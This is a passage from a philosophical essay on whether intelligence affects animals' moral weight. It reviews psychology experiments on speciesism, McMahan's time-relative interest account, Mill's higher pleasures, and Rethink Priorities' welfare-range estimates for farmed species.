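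In the second study, 143 people in Britain who ate pork read about pigs, tapirs or trablans. Some read that the animal compared well with dogs in intelligence, and others that it compared badly. They rated, from 0 to 100, how bad and guilty they felt about eating the animal and about its treatment, and how wrong it was to eat it. In the third study, 117 people in Britain read about pigs. Half gave their own reactions, and half predicted those of John, a dog owner whose favourite food is bacon. The table gives the average scores for moral standing.

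| Study | Animal and point of view | Low intelligence | High intelligence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Pigs, own view | 43.7 | 52.7 | 9.0 |
| Second | Tapirs, own view | 62.2 | 78.3 | 16.1 |
| Second | Trablans, own view | 54.4 | 77.2 | 22.8 |
| Third | Pigs, own view | 33.5 | 42.9 | 9.5 |
| Third | Pigs, John's view | 29.3 | 59.6 | 30.3 |

Piazza and Loughnan's conclusion that intelligence becomes "conveniently irrelevant" when we are the ones eating the animal is too strong. Both studies found a rise of about nine points for people's own views of pigs. Neither rise was statistically significant, but finding one in both studies looks more like a small effect than none. In the second study, the effect of intelligence also did not differ reliably between the three animals, since chance alone would produce differences that large about a third of the time.

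The third study gives better evidence. The gap between people's own reactions and those they predicted for John was larger than chance would easily explain, and Piazza and Loughnan found the same pattern when they pooled two earlier samples, which had 168 people in total. But predicting John's reaction differs from judging how much pigs matter. Participants may have overestimated how readily other people change their minds. John also has a dog, which gives him a special reason to feel uneasy when he learns that pigs are cleverer than dogs.

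Faunalytics' *Meat Consumption, Moral Reasoning, And Age* describes a similar study about cows. Adults expected John to feel bad about eating an intelligent cow but did not change their own judgement, while children answered the same way for John as for themselves. Piazza and Loughnan also mention an unpublished study of 120 people. Those more committed to eating meat were less interested in reading about the intelligence of pigs (a correlation of −0.28), but no less interested in reading about that of dogs. Overall, the evidence suggests that people play down facts about the animals they eat, but not that they ignore them completely.

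### Is it intelligence or species?

People who say that humans matter more because they are more intelligent may have a different reason for favouring them. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Humans first* by separating intelligence from species. In one experiment, 250 Americans had to decide who should get a life-saving medicine. The candidates were chimpanzees and cognitively impaired humans, each with either lower or higher mental capacities. The researchers told participants that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had exactly the same capacities, and that all the candidates could suffer equally.

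When the human and the chimpanzee both had higher capacities, 78% favoured saving the human and 3.2% the chimpanzee. When the chimpanzee had higher capacities than the human, 66% still favoured the human and 13.6% the chimpanzee. The rest thought it equally right to save either. Intelligence made some difference, but much less than species did.

Participants also gave intelligence more weight when choosing between two chimpanzees than between two humans. 48% favoured saving the chimpanzee with higher capacities, but only 32.4% favoured saving the human with higher capacities, and 67.2% thought it equally right to save either human. Caviola and colleagues suggest that giving capacities more weight in animals than in humans may itself be a form of speciesism. Kagan could reply that an impaired human might have been a person in the full sense, but few participants are likely to have had this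 in mind.

In a second experiment, 253 participants considered hypothetical chimpanzees whose enhanced minds equalled or surpassed those of ordinary humans. Even when the chimpanzee was more intelligent than the human, 53.3% favoured the human and 28.9% the chimpanzee.

Another experiment tested the idea that all humans matter more because humans typically reason. Caviola and colleagues asked 559 people about aliens called "Atlans", whose species was typically either as intelligent as humans or much less intelligent. About 55% favoured humans over Atlans from the intelligent species and 60% favoured them over Atlans from the less intelligent one, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the alternative was a monkey, 85% favoured the human. Philosophers can still argue that what is typical of a species matters morally, but this does not seem to be why most people favour humans.

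People can favour humans without thinking that humans have a higher moral status. Many participants thought that intelligent aliens should put their own species first, even ahead of humans. This resembles loyalty to one's family. Parents who save their own child don't usually think that the child has a higher moral status than other children. But loyalty to humans cannot explain why participants were more willing to harm a monkey than an Atlan for a human's benefit (57% against 35%), although they rated typical monkeys and Atlans as about equally intelligent. Caviola and colleagues suspect that people are biased against animals specifically, but they consider the evidence preliminary.

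*The moral standing of animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2019) found that people value some species less than others, and that their beliefs about the animals' intelligence and sentience don't fully explain the difference.

Children favour humans less strongly than adults do. In two studies with 622 participants in total, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) asked adults and children aged five to nine whom to save. Almost all the adults chose one human over 100 dogs or pigs, whereas most of the children chose ten pigs over one human. *Becoming speciesist*, by Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, varied the intelligence of humans and monkeys in studies in the United States and Spain. Children were again less likely than adults to favour humans, whatever the individuals' capacities. Participants also tended to favour the more intelligent individual of either species, though children did so less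 consistently. The age difference does not show whether adults have learned a prejudice or something true about what humans lose when they die.

### The case for distrusting the intuition

A debunking argument challenges a belief by explaining why people would hold it whether or not it was true. If loyalty explains why a football fan is certain that his team deserved a penalty, his certainty is little evidence of a foul. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (Kahane and Caviola, 2022) considers whether findings about the sources of our intuitions about animals could debunk those intuitions in a similar way.

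One argument against the intuition that intelligence matters is that people benefit from using animals, and so have a motive to think that animals matter less. Intelligence is a convenient reason because humans have more of it. If people cared about intelligence itself, they would become much more concerned about pigs when they learned how clever pigs are, and they would give medicine to a clever chimpanzee rather than to a less clever human. Most people do neither, so they seem to use intelligence to excuse what they already do. Their feeling that it matters is therefore weak evidence that it does.

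Theriault and Young recount a similar case, the debate at Valladolid in 1550–51 over whether Spain could enslave the indigenous people of the Americas. Sepúlveda defended enslavement by arguing that they were uncivilised, and Las Casas replied that they had sophisticated languages, laws and civilisations. Neither side's case depended on whether the victims could suffer. Spain had much to gain from Sepúlveda's conclusion, which is a good reason to distrust his judgement about who was rational.

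But the debunking argument is limited, because selective use of a standard discredits the person who applies it without showing that the standard is false. A tax inspector who investigates only people he dislikes abuses his position, but those people may still owe the tax. In the same debate, Las Casas could defend the victims without rejecting rationality as a standard, by showing that Sepúlveda had applied it dishonestly.

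Piazza and Loughnan's results give some support to using intelligence as a standard for moral weight. If eating pigs distorts people's judgement, their judgement should be more reliable about animals they have no interest in eating, and they gave intelligence the most weight when judging those animals. Correcting for the bias would therefore mean caring more about pigs because they are intelligent. The experiments by Caviola and colleagues count more against this standard, because they suggest that people who cite intelligence to explain why humans come first are often mistaken about their own reasons. But some participants in those experiments also gave extra weight to intelligence when both candidates were chimpanzees, which a wish to favour humans cannot explain.

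The debunker can reply that the argument was meant to show that the intuition is poor evidence, not that the standard is false, so anyone who gives intelligence extra weight needs another argument. This is fair, but the intuition that survives also supports the hierarchical view less than it may seem to, because nearly all these experiments concern killing, eating or saving lives. Someone could save the cleverer chimpanzee because it has more to lose by dying and still think that a toothache matters equally in both. To test the hierarchical view of suffering, psychologists would have to ask about cases like Lloyd's stubbed toes.

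### Concern for suffering has causes too

A defender of intelligence can also reply that our concern for suffering has psychological causes, just as our respect for intelligence does. According to Theriault and Young, psychologists think that emotional empathy probably began as a response to close relatives and later extended to others. Some of the brain regions that are active when a person is in pain are also active when a coloured light signals that someone else is about to get an electric shock. If explaining an intuition were enough to discredit it, the intuition that suffering matters would be discredited too.

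People also apply their concern for suffering selectively. Caviola and colleagues cite research in which people played down animals' capacity to suffer when they thought of those animals as food. Hardly anyone would infer from this that suffering is irrelevant. If being applied selectively does not discredit concern for suffering, it cannot by itself discredit concern for intelligence.

But a woman with toothache can tell from her own case, without empathy, that pain is bad. She might doubt, as Carlson does, that this gives strangers a reason to help her, but her judgement that the pain is bad for her does not depend on her sympathies or on what she likes to eat. Her experience gives her no reason to think that the same pain would matter less if she were less intelligent. She was much less intelligent when she was two, and an earache was presumably no less awful then. Kagan and McMahan could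 agree that the two pains are equally awful, but then they cannot support their view by appealing to what pain is like and have to rely more heavily on the intuition.

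## Does intelligence make suffering or death worse for the one who undergoes it?

Unitarians reject the status multiplier, but they can still think that breaking a leg is worse for a woman than for a cow, because the woman may lose more from it. Her intelligence then increases w, the loss of welfare, without changing how much each unit of that loss counts. The injury could instead be worse for the cow, because she understands so little of what is happening to her. Writers on both sides have good arguments but few measurements to support them.

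### Three ways a person's pain can be worse

McMahan describes three ways intelligence can affect how bad an episode of suffering is. The first is that suffering interferes with other good things. A week of back pain may stop a composer from finishing a piece or enjoying her friends' company, while a creature with a very simple mind misses only a few passive pleasures, such as warmth. McMahan calls these losses opportunity costs and thinks most animals' losses fall somewhere in between.

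The opportunities an individual loses to an injury also depend on its circumstances. A wolf with an injured foot cannot hunt or keep up with its pack, but an accountant with the same injury can work from home. Intelligent beings have more ways to avoid such losses, even though they may have more to lose.

Suffering can also do lasting damage. McMahan's example is sexual abuse in childhood, which can turn what would have been a long and happy life into a miserable one. He thinks early suffering usually does less harm to an animal's later life than to a person's, because persons tend to live longer and can reach much higher levels of welfare. But a long life is not a sign of intelligence, since giant tortoises can outlive humans. Animals can also suffer lasting damage. Rethink Priorities' *Differences in the intensity of valenced experience across species*, a review by Jason Schukraft, cites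 research on rats that grew up alone and became aggressive and afraid of new things. It also describes dogs that received repeated electric shocks they could not avoid. The dogs eventually stopped trying to escape, and later sat still even when they could.

The third way is through understanding. A runner may hardly mind an ache in her leg if she thinks yesterday's race caused it, but the same ache will frighten her if she thinks it is a tumour. McMahan notes that understanding can make suffering better or worse, so this is not a general reason to think that persons suffer more.

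McMahan describes all three effects as extrinsic to the suffering. That is right for the composer's unfinished piece, which is a loss in addition to her pain. It is less clear for the runner, because her fear is itself a form of suffering.

### When a being cannot understand its pain

Akhtar (2012), in *Animal Pain and Welfare*, argues that a given amount of pain may sometimes be worse for animals than for humans because animals have less awareness of themselves and of time. People can often make pain more bearable by expecting it to end, remembering times without it or thinking about something else. They can also accept it for the sake of a later benefit, as when someone sits through an hour of dental work to save a tooth. An animal that can do none of this can attend only to what it feels now.

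Akhtar, quoted by Schukraft, speculates that beings with only a rudimentary sense of time and self may be the worst off. They could remember pain and dread it, but could not comfort themselves with the thought that it will stop. Schukraft thinks that many birds and mammals might be in this position. If so, animals of intermediate intelligence might suffer more than either humans or much simpler creatures.

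Donald Broom, an animal welfare scientist, thinks intelligence can make suffering either worse or easier to bear. In *Cognitive ability and sentience*, Broom (2007) says that an animal with a sophisticated brain may find a pain more disturbing because it realises that the pain signals a serious risk. But he says humans may suffer less than fish from some pains because they can tell themselves that the pain will not last. He also thinks that fear is likely to affect an animal much more if it cannot analyse the danger. In *Considering animals' feelings*, Broom (2016) repeats that a complex animal may find a given pain easier to tolerate than a simpler animal would, and calls for more research on how cognition helps animals cope.

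Akhtar and Broom mainly reason about what different minds can do. Most of the relevant data come from humans. In studies that Schukraft cites, people felt a familiar pain less intensely, but anxious anticipation could make them more sensitive to pain. People who were better at ignoring distractions tended to be less sensitive to pain. Those who thought their pain was unfair judged it more severe, though researchers have not established why. These results make it plausible that thinking can change how much something hurts. But the studies compare humans with one another, so they do not show what the same injury is like for an animal that lacks these abilities altogether.

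One experiment on rats tests whether animals fear pain as well as feel it. Rakover published it in 1975 and describes it in *Animals Suffer Too* (2019), a reply to Akhtar. He first gave rats electric shocks in one box while a light was on, so that they learned to fear the light. He then moved each rat to a second box, opened a hatch to the first and switched on the light there. The first box was now safe, but the floor of the second delivered shocks that grew stronger in steps of 0.1 milliamps. The rats stayed until the shock was about 23% as strong as the original. For example, a rat that had received 2 milliamps in the first box would put up with about 0.46 milliamps before returning to it.

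If rats feel the fear that they show, their suffering goes beyond the immediate sensation of pain. That would count against the view that animals live entirely in the present. Rakover also concludes that rats behave more rationally than people, who put off going to the dentist until they are in far greater pain. That comparison is weak, because he ran the experiment only on rats and relies on everyday examples for humans. As for which of them suffers more, he admits that we have no way to measure how much suffering thinking adds for either.

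### Do slow learners need stronger pain?

The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins (2011) gives a different reason why less intelligent animals might suffer more. He sees no reason to assume, as he says most people do without question, that the capacity to feel pain increases with the ability to think, since pain seems as basic as seeing a colour. Its function is to teach an animal not to repeat whatever injured it. A clever animal can work out what to avoid, so a mild pain may be enough, but a less intelligent one might need "a massive wallop of pain" to learn the same lesson. Barash, in *Even Worms Feel Pain*, agrees that creatures with smaller brains may have a greater need for pain.

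Dawkins offers this as a possibility and cites no data for it. Schukraft considers similar reasoning and calls it "entirely speculative", because learning may depend more on how regularly a signal occurs than on how strong it is. Even a slow learner might quickly come to avoid hornets if they stung it every time. Some researchers have drawn the opposite conclusion from the link between pain and learning. An animal that lives only a few weeks has little time to benefit from what it learns, so evolution may have made it less sensitive to pain.

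It is also doubtful that a stronger signal has to hurt more. Broom mentions that even a headless locust can learn from shocks to its feet, and says learning alone is not evidence of awareness. If an animal can learn without feeling anything, a poor learner might need a stronger nerve signal without needing worse pain.

In *But can they suffer?*, Understanding Animal Research, an organisation that supports experiments on animals, accepts Dawkins's main point but objects that he ignores anticipation, which can make even a pinprick worse. The organisation is right about anticipation, but this does not refute Dawkins, because an injury might cause a calf more pain than it causes a man, even if only the man had spent the previous night dreading it.

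Dawkins concludes that we have no general reason to think animals feel pain less acutely than we do, and that we should give them the benefit of the doubt. He would therefore treat branding cattle and castrating them without anaesthetic as morally equivalent to doing the same to humans. His conclusion about pain is reasonable, but the claim of moral equivalence goes too far. Even if branding hurts a calf as much as it hurts a man, the man may also feel humiliated for years.

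### How intense are other animals' feelings?

After reviewing evidence from different species, Schukraft concludes that humans' good and bad feelings probably have roughly the same range of intensity as those of other mammals. Most of the brain regions that scientists associate with pleasure and pain in humans have counterparts in other mammals, and the chemistry of emotion is very similar. In humans, fast brain rhythms called gamma oscillations vary with how much pain people report. They also seem to vary with pain in mice and rats.

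The similarities between humans and other mammals put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that humans feel things far more intensely. But similar species could still have different ranges of intensity, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to compare the intensity of feelings between species.

Schukraft treats intelligence as a bundle of separate abilities, some of which might increase the intensity of feeling while others reduce it. He is more confident that a richer emotional life widens the range of intensity. In one study he cites, people with severe depression lost about 80% of their wellbeing on average, nearly twice as much as people in extreme pain. Animals that can become depressed may therefore be able to suffer in a way that others cannot. It is hard to tell which animals can become depressed. When researchers shook fruit flies repeatedly over several days, the flies ate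 much less of a sweet reward, which resembles the loss of interest in depressed people. But a fly might lose its appetite without feeling anything.

Schukraft doubts, on evolutionary grounds, that any sentient species has only extraordinarily mild feelings or only extraordinarily strong ones. Pain that was always barely noticeable would hardly motivate an animal to escape danger, and an animal overwhelmed by every feeling could not make sensible decisions. Feelings could still differ greatly in strength between species.

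The evidence is much thinner beyond mammals, partly because scientists have studied other animals less and partly because their brains are harder to compare with ours. Broom notes that birds do some of their complex processing in the striatum, while mammals use the cerebral cortex, so the lack of a familiar structure is weak evidence that an animal lacks the ability. Behaviour can mislead even among mammals. A mouse in a new place may urinate to mark it, whereas a rat may do so out of fear. Injured dogs make a lot of noise, which may bring help from the group, but injured sheep stay quiet because noise attracts predators.

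Researchers have developed scales for reading pain in the faces of rats, rabbits and horses, but they cannot compare a score for one species with a score for another. Experiments also measure how much food an animal will give up to avoid a shock. They show how bad the shock is for a fish compared with going hungry, but not compared with the same shock for a human. Numerical estimates of welfare ranges have to start from this evidence.

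### What a painless death takes away

Most philosophers who think a painless death can be bad for the one who dies think so because of the good life it takes away. On the simplest version of this view, the harm is the amount of good in the lost years, so intelligence would matter only if it made those years better. McMahan adds a second factor, the strength of the psychological links between the being that dies and the future self it would have had, such as memories and lasting desires and intentions. He calls a being's stake in its future, based on both factors, its time-relative interest.

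*The Badness of Death* (2024), which defends McMahan's account against three proposed counterexamples, identifies two assumptions behind it. The first is that psychological unity is part of what justifies our concern for our own future. The second is that remaining the same individual does not justify that concern by itself. Suppose a man learns that a disease will soon erase all his memories, tastes and plans, but that his body will live on happily for 40 years with a new personality. He would probably take little comfort in those 40 years, even if he believed that the happy man would still be him.

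A simple way to calculate a time-relative interest is to multiply the good in each future year by the strength of the link to that year, from 0 to 1, and add up the results. Suppose a pig and a hen each die three years early, and each lost year would have contained 10 units of good. The figures for the links are invented.

| Lost year | Good in the year | Pig's link | Pig's interest | Hen's link | Hen's interest |
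|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Second | 10 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Third | 10 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | | 18 | | 6 |

Both animals lose 30 units of good life, but death is three times as bad for the pig. A unitarian can accept this, because the discount affects only how much each animal loses.

Even with the discount, an animal's death can be worse than a human's. McMahan accepts that the pig in his transplant example has a stronger interest in living than the dying man, despite its weaker links to its future.

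*Stacking time relative interests* (2019) points out that the account explains why an early abortion does not harm the embryo. The embryo has no mental life, and so no psychological link to the person it would have become. A newborn has weak links to its adult self, so death harms it at least slightly. But a newborn that dies loses about 20 more years than a woman who dies at 20, and many people will find it hard to believe that death is much less bad for the baby.

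Much depends on what kind of link between a being and its later self is enough to give it an interest in living. *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account* assumes that a continuing capacity for consciousness alone does not give a being even a weak interest in living. Someone who rejects this assumption could say that even the simplest sentient animals lose something when they die. Other philosophers are stricter than McMahan and hold that death is bad only for those who want to go on living. That seems too strict, since a happy toddler with no idea of death surely has a lot to lose.

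A practical objection is that nobody knows how to measure the discount. There is no unit for psychological links and no rule for weighing a memory against a desire. It is also hard to tell which links an animal has. Broom cites evidence that fish can avoid a place for months or even years after meeting a predator or getting caught on a hook there. This may be a link with the past, but a fish could dislike the place without remembering what happened there. Evidence that animals can recall past events or imagine future ones is limited to birds and mammals, and even that evidence is controversial.

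The ability to picture the future might also be the wrong thing to look for. A woman learning Spanish has a project that connects one year of her life to the next, even if she rarely pictures herself speaking it fluently. A bird building a nest might likewise have an aim that lasts for days without imagining the chicks.

The result depends heavily on the strength of the links, which is uncertain. If the hen's links were twice as strong as in the table, her interest would be 12, or two-thirds of the pig's. If they were half as strong, it would be 3, or one-sixth of the pig's. McMahan's account gives a reason to think that death is usually worse for animals with more connected minds, but it does not yet provide a way to measure how much worse.

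### Mill's higher pleasures

The table assumed that a year of life was equally good for the pig and the hen. If intelligence gives access to better goods, more intelligent animals have more to lose from death, and from any pain that keeps them from enjoying those goods. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian of the generation after Bentham, argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. He counted one pleasure as higher than another if nearly everyone who has experienced both prefers it and would not give it up for any amount of the other.

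Mill believed that such judges would choose pleasures that exercise the intellect, the imagination and the moral feelings. He observed that few people would agree to become an animal, even for all the pleasures an animal can have. He concluded that it is better to be a dissatisfied human than a satisfied pig. If the pig disagrees, he said, that is because, unlike the human, it knows only its own side of the question.

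One objection is that the human knows only one side too. She has enjoyed eating and lying in the sun, but never with a pig's sense of smell or its freedom from worries about tomorrow. She can decide whether she prefers poetry to human bodily pleasures, but that does not tell her how good a pig's pleasures are for the pig.

Mill's defenders could make the more modest claim that humans can enjoy both higher and lower pleasures, while pigs can enjoy only lower ones. This is plausible, but access to more kinds of pleasure does not guarantee more pleasure or a better life. Mill himself said that a being with higher faculties needs more to make it happy and can probably suffer more acutely.

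People's refusal to become pigs is not good evidence either. Mill thought it came mainly from a sense of dignity, which need not reflect how enjoyable a pig's life is. McMahan's account suggests another explanation. Becoming a pig would destroy nearly all a woman's memories, friendships and plans, so she would have little reason to look forward to the pig's pleasures. For the same reason, she might refuse to become a happier and cleverer human who had no psychological connection to her.

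Mill also has to explain why some people who know both kinds of pleasure choose the lower. He replied that they have usually lost their capacity for the higher kind, often because they lacked opportunities to use it. This may be true of some, but if Mill can disqualify every judge who disagrees with him, his test could never show that he is wrong.

Objective-list theorists do not need Mill's judges, because they can say that knowledge and friendship are good in themselves. But they have to justify what they put on the list. Humans wrote these lists, and may have overvalued what humans do well.

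Even if Mill was right about pleasures, his argument does not show that bodily pain is worse for more intelligent beings. An illness might be worse for a philosopher than for a pig because it stops her from reading and thinking, but that would not make a burn hurt her more than it hurts the pig.

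## Can moral weight be estimated across species?

Charities and governments sometimes have to choose between helping animals of different species, or between helping animals and helping people. Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project, which ran from May 2021 to February 2023, estimated how much welfare 11 farmed species can gain or lose compared with humans. The philosopher Bob Fischer led the project and edited a book about it, *Weighing animal welfare* (2024), which covers neuron counts, the reliability of intuitions and the project's estimates. In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer says the book keeps the project's basic method but explains its limitations more fully.

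### What the project assumes

The project assumes hedonism, on which only good and bad feelings affect welfare. It also assumes the unitarian view, which makes m equal to 1 for every species in the product p × w × m, so any difference in moral weight must come from p or w.

The project limits w by estimating each species' welfare range, the difference between the worst and the best welfare a being can have at a time. For humans, the "best" is the average welfare of an average person in full health, not the greatest pleasure a human body can produce. Rethink Priorities also restricts the range to what is normal for a species, because the enormous pleasure a genetically engineered pig might one day feel would not be evidence about the pigs on farms now.

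A chicken with a third of a human's welfare range would not be worth a third of a person, because the range describes capacity for welfare at a single time and people live much longer than chickens. Rethink Priorities gives the example of an animal with half the human range that lives for 10 years, compared with 80 for a human. Over a lifetime, its capacity for welfare is 0.5 × 10/80, or one-sixteenth of a human's.

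### From traits to numbers

Nobody can directly measure the worst pain a carp can feel, so the project looked for traits that might go with stronger feelings. It started from theories about what feelings are for. Feelings may indicate to an animal how good or bad something is, give it a common scale for comparing options, or help it learn. On any of these theories, an animal with a more detailed picture of the world, harder decisions to make or a richer emotional life might have a use for a wider range of feeling.

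Researchers then searched the scientific literature for evidence of more than 90 traits. These included parental care, a concept of oneself, and reversal learning, which is the ability to stop doing something that used to bring a reward and do something else instead. Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, explains how the project turned the evidence into numbers:

1. The researchers rated how likely it was that a species had each trait. "Likely yes" meant a probability between 0.75 and 1, and "lean yes" one between 0.5 and 0.75. "Unknown" counted as 0.
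2. A computer used these probabilities to decide at random which traits the species had, and repeated this 10,000 times.
3. It added up the traits in each run. Traits that the team was confident about counted five times as much as the others.
4. It applied a formula to the total and divided the result by the result for humans, assuming that humans have every trait.
5. It adjusted the answer for the possibility that some species have more experience per second than humans.
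6. It multiplied the answer by the probability that the species is sentient.

The adjustment in step 5 uses the speed at which a flickering light starts to look steady, which differs between species. Jason Schukraft thought there was a 70% chance that species differ in the speed of their experience in a way that matters morally, and a 40% chance that this flicker threshold roughly tracks the speed of experience. The project multiplied the two and gave the adjustment a weight of 28%.

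For step 6, the team started from estimates that three researchers had published in 2019. It raised a species' probability of sentience if the species had more of the relevant abilities than unconscious processes in humans, and lowered it if the species had fewer. The team deliberately kept these changes small, though Duffy calls their size somewhat arbitrary.

The team gave each of its eight formulas for step 4 an equal chance of being correct. It then added a ninth model, based only on neuron count, with the same weight as each of the others. The table gives Rethink Priorities' published figures for seven of the species, with Duffy's median probabilities of sentience. The human range is 1, and a 0 means less than 0.0005.

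| Species | Probability of sentience | Range, 5th percentile | Range, median | Range, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.973 | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.904 | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.775 | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.328 | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.422 | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.327 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Shrimps | 0.311 | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |

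These ranges already include the probability of sentience, p, so multiplying them by p again counts it twice. Dividing by p gives a rough estimate of a species' range if it were certainly sentient. For bees, this is 0.071 ÷ 0.422, or about 0.17.

Rethink Priorities does not appear to have published a newer table in 2025 or 2026. Fischer has said that the project now endorses the book's estimates, which are reportedly higher for some small animals, including shrimps. *Discussions of P(sentience) of small animals miss the point* gives the book's probability that shrimps are sentient as 40%.

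Rethink Priorities estimates that bees have a larger welfare range than salmon, a result it admits it finds implausible. It kept the result because it had no principled way to correct it and worried about being biased towards vertebrates. According to Duffy, the 2019 estimates did not cover salmon, so the team used the starting probability of sentience for crabs, which was lower than the one for bees. If we divide the salmon's 0.056 by its probability of sentience, we get about 0.17, the same as for bees. The bees' larger range therefore seems to come almost entirely from their higher probability of sentience, not from evidence that they feel things more strongly.

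### Hens in cages and years of human life

Health economists measure harm to people in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to the loss of one year of healthy life. To express harm to hens in the same unit, Rethink Priorities assumes, for illustration, that a hen is on average half as badly off as a hen can be in a conventional cage, and a quarter as badly off as a hen can be in a cage-free barn.

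The barn therefore spares the hen a quarter of the negative part of her range. If we use the median for chickens and assume that pleasure and pain are symmetric, a year in the cage instead of the barn amounts to 0.25 × 0.332 = 0.083 DALYs. On these figures, keeping 12 hens in cages for a year is about as bad as taking one year of healthy life from a person. The number of hens is five at the 95th percentile and 2,000 at the 5th.

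The calculation divides the range into a positive and a negative part because it matters where an improvement leaves the animal. For example, a hen whose range runs from −5 to 5 might start at −5, the worst possible state. An improvement worth 60% of the negative part raises her to −2, so her life still contains more bad than good. An improvement worth 60% of the whole range raises her to 1. Someone who adds up everyone's welfare would conclude that breeding another hen at −2 makes the world worse, while breeding one at 1 makes it better.

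Two ranges of the same size can also be split differently between negative and positive welfare. If a hen's range ran from −9 to 1, it would still be 10 units wide, but moving her from the cage to the barn would gain 2.25 units instead of 1.25. With a human range from −50 to 50, the gain would be 0.045 DALYs instead of 0.025. Rethink Priorities makes the same point with a human range from 0 to 100 and reports a gain of 0.225, but the correct result from its numbers is 2.25 ÷ 100 = 0.0225.

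### What intelligence adds to a score

Many of the project's traits are cognitive, and it treats them as evidence of how strongly an animal can feel, not as a source of moral status. How much they raise an animal's score depends on the formula. For example, an imaginary animal might have 12 of 20 emotional traits and 10 of 30 cognitive ones, with every trait given the same weight.

| Formula | Calculation | Welfare range |
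|---|---|---|
| Share of all traits | 22/50 | 0.44 |
| The same share, cubed | (22/50)³ | 0.09 |
| Emotional traits only | 12/20 | 0.60 |
| Emotional traits divided by cognitive traits | (12/10) ÷ (20/30) | 1.80 |

The project's eight models include one that cubes the total and one that divides emotional traits by cognitive traits. The division reflects the idea that thinking weakens feeling. Akhtar similarly suggested that people can make pain more bearable by thinking about something else. Dividing this way gives animals higher scores for having fewer cognitive abilities, which helps explain why some of the published ranges extend above 1.

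Removing the cognitive traits raises the imaginary animal's score from 0.44 to 0.60, but it would not raise the score of every real species. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* reports that many of the least-studied traits are emotional ones, and an unknown trait counts as absent. If researchers had confirmed only 4 of the 20 emotional traits in the imaginary animal, removing the cognitive ones would lower its score from 14/50, or 0.28, to 4/20, or 0.20. For a poorly studied animal, evidence of intelligence may partly make up for missing evidence about emotion.

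### The case for counting neurons

Counting neurons avoids these choices. Scientists can do it in species whose emotions nobody has studied, and they don't have to decide whether parental care matters more than navigation. If feeling depends on neuronal activity, it is reasonable to expect that a brain with more neurons can feel more. A more speculative argument is that a large brain contains many conscious systems, each with its own pain. Rethink Priorities left this idea out of its calculations because it is highly controversial.

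If a species' welfare range were proportional to its number of neurons, the human range would be about 190 times a pig's, 400 times a chicken's and a million times a shrimp's. The objection is that many neurons may have nothing to do with feeling. *Reasons to be skeptical of Rethink Priorities' Moral Weights* gives the example of neurons that a person uses for mathematics. It adds that neurons differ in size, firing speed and number of connections, so two animals with the same number of neurons could feel very differently.

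These objections are strongest against strict proportionality. A commenter on the essay points out that the estimates in Fischer's book fit a less steep rule, in which a species' range is its neuron count, as a fraction of the human count, raised to the power of 0.188. A chicken has about 0.24% as many neurons as a human, so the rule gives it a range of about 0.32, close to the published median of 0.332. The commenter chose the exponent to fit the estimates, so the match does not confirm them. But it suggests that someone who trusts neuron counts can reach similar figures if each extra neuron adds less than the one before.

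Rethink Priorities describes the weight it gives to neuron counts as a kind of compromise with people who trust them more. Duffy ran the calculation with and without the neuron model. Including it lowered the medians of large animals only slightly, with the median for pigs falling from 0.565 to 0.512. The median for shrimps fell proportionally more, from 0.045 to 0.029. The 5th percentile for pigs fell from 0.199 to 0.005, which is the ratio of a pig's neuron count to a human's. The very low ends of the published intervals therefore come mostly from a model that Rethink Priorities largely distrusts.

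### Do the traits track feeling?

The most basic objection is that nobody knows how the traits relate to the intensity of feeling. *Welfare comparisons within and across species* calls this underdetermination, meaning that the same data fit more than one conclusion. If a pig squeals louder than a sheep after the same injury, the pig may be in more pain, or pigs may squeal louder at the same level of pain. Observing more squeals would not settle which is true.

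Rethink Priorities shares some of this scepticism. It says it could have dropped doubtful traits if there were an independent way to check a welfare range. There isn't one, so it included any trait that some reasonable theory connects with feeling. This sensibly avoids relying on a single theory, but the doubtful traits remain doubtful. For instance, *Reasons to be skeptical* questions whether a capacity for anxiety widens an animal's welfare range at all, since anxiety might crowd out other emotions and leave the worst experience no more intense.

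The project also records each trait as present or absent, although many come in degrees. A shrimp and a bonobo could therefore both count as social. The essay argues that a list of 5,000 traits would probably have produced very different results, because cognitively sophisticated animals have many narrow abilities that simpler animals lack. That is probably true, but a longer list would not necessarily be better. Adding a separate entry for every kind of puzzle a chimpanzee can solve would raise the chimpanzee's score without providing any evidence that it feels more.

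Rethink Priorities concedes that finer distinctions could change its figures significantly. For example, if there turned out to be ten levels of reversal learning and shrimps reached only the second, their score could fall. It also concedes that its estimates may be too high because scientists rarely publish evidence that an animal lacks a trait. It thinks this could justify reducing them by 25% to 50%, but not by 90%, because further research will probably find some of the traits now marked "unknown", which lowered the scores by being counted as absent.

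### If hedonism is false

Someone who thinks that knowledge and friendship are good in themselves could object that the project leaves out much of what humans have to lose. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare, even if not all of it, so a different theory would probably change the estimated differences between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten. Elsewhere, Rethink Priorities says that rejecting hedonism might reduce the animals' figures by about two-thirds, but not by much more. A reduction of two-thirds would lower the median for chickens to about 0.11 and raise the number of caged hens needed to equal one DALY from 12 to about 36.

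The reply will not persuade anyone who thinks a human life gets most of its value from things other than feeling. But their disagreement mainly affects comparisons between whole lives, or between pain and the loss of a healthy year. Fischer notes that, assuming hedonism, the figures are estimates of how intense an animal's feelings can be. If the figures are accurate, they can still help someone compare a hen's broken bone with a human's, even if knowledge and friendship are good in themselves.

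A defender of the hierarchical view would also apply a status multiplier. Rethink Priorities thinks this view is very hard to defend, but people who hold it can still use the organization's method and apply the multiplier afterwards.

### The two envelopes problem

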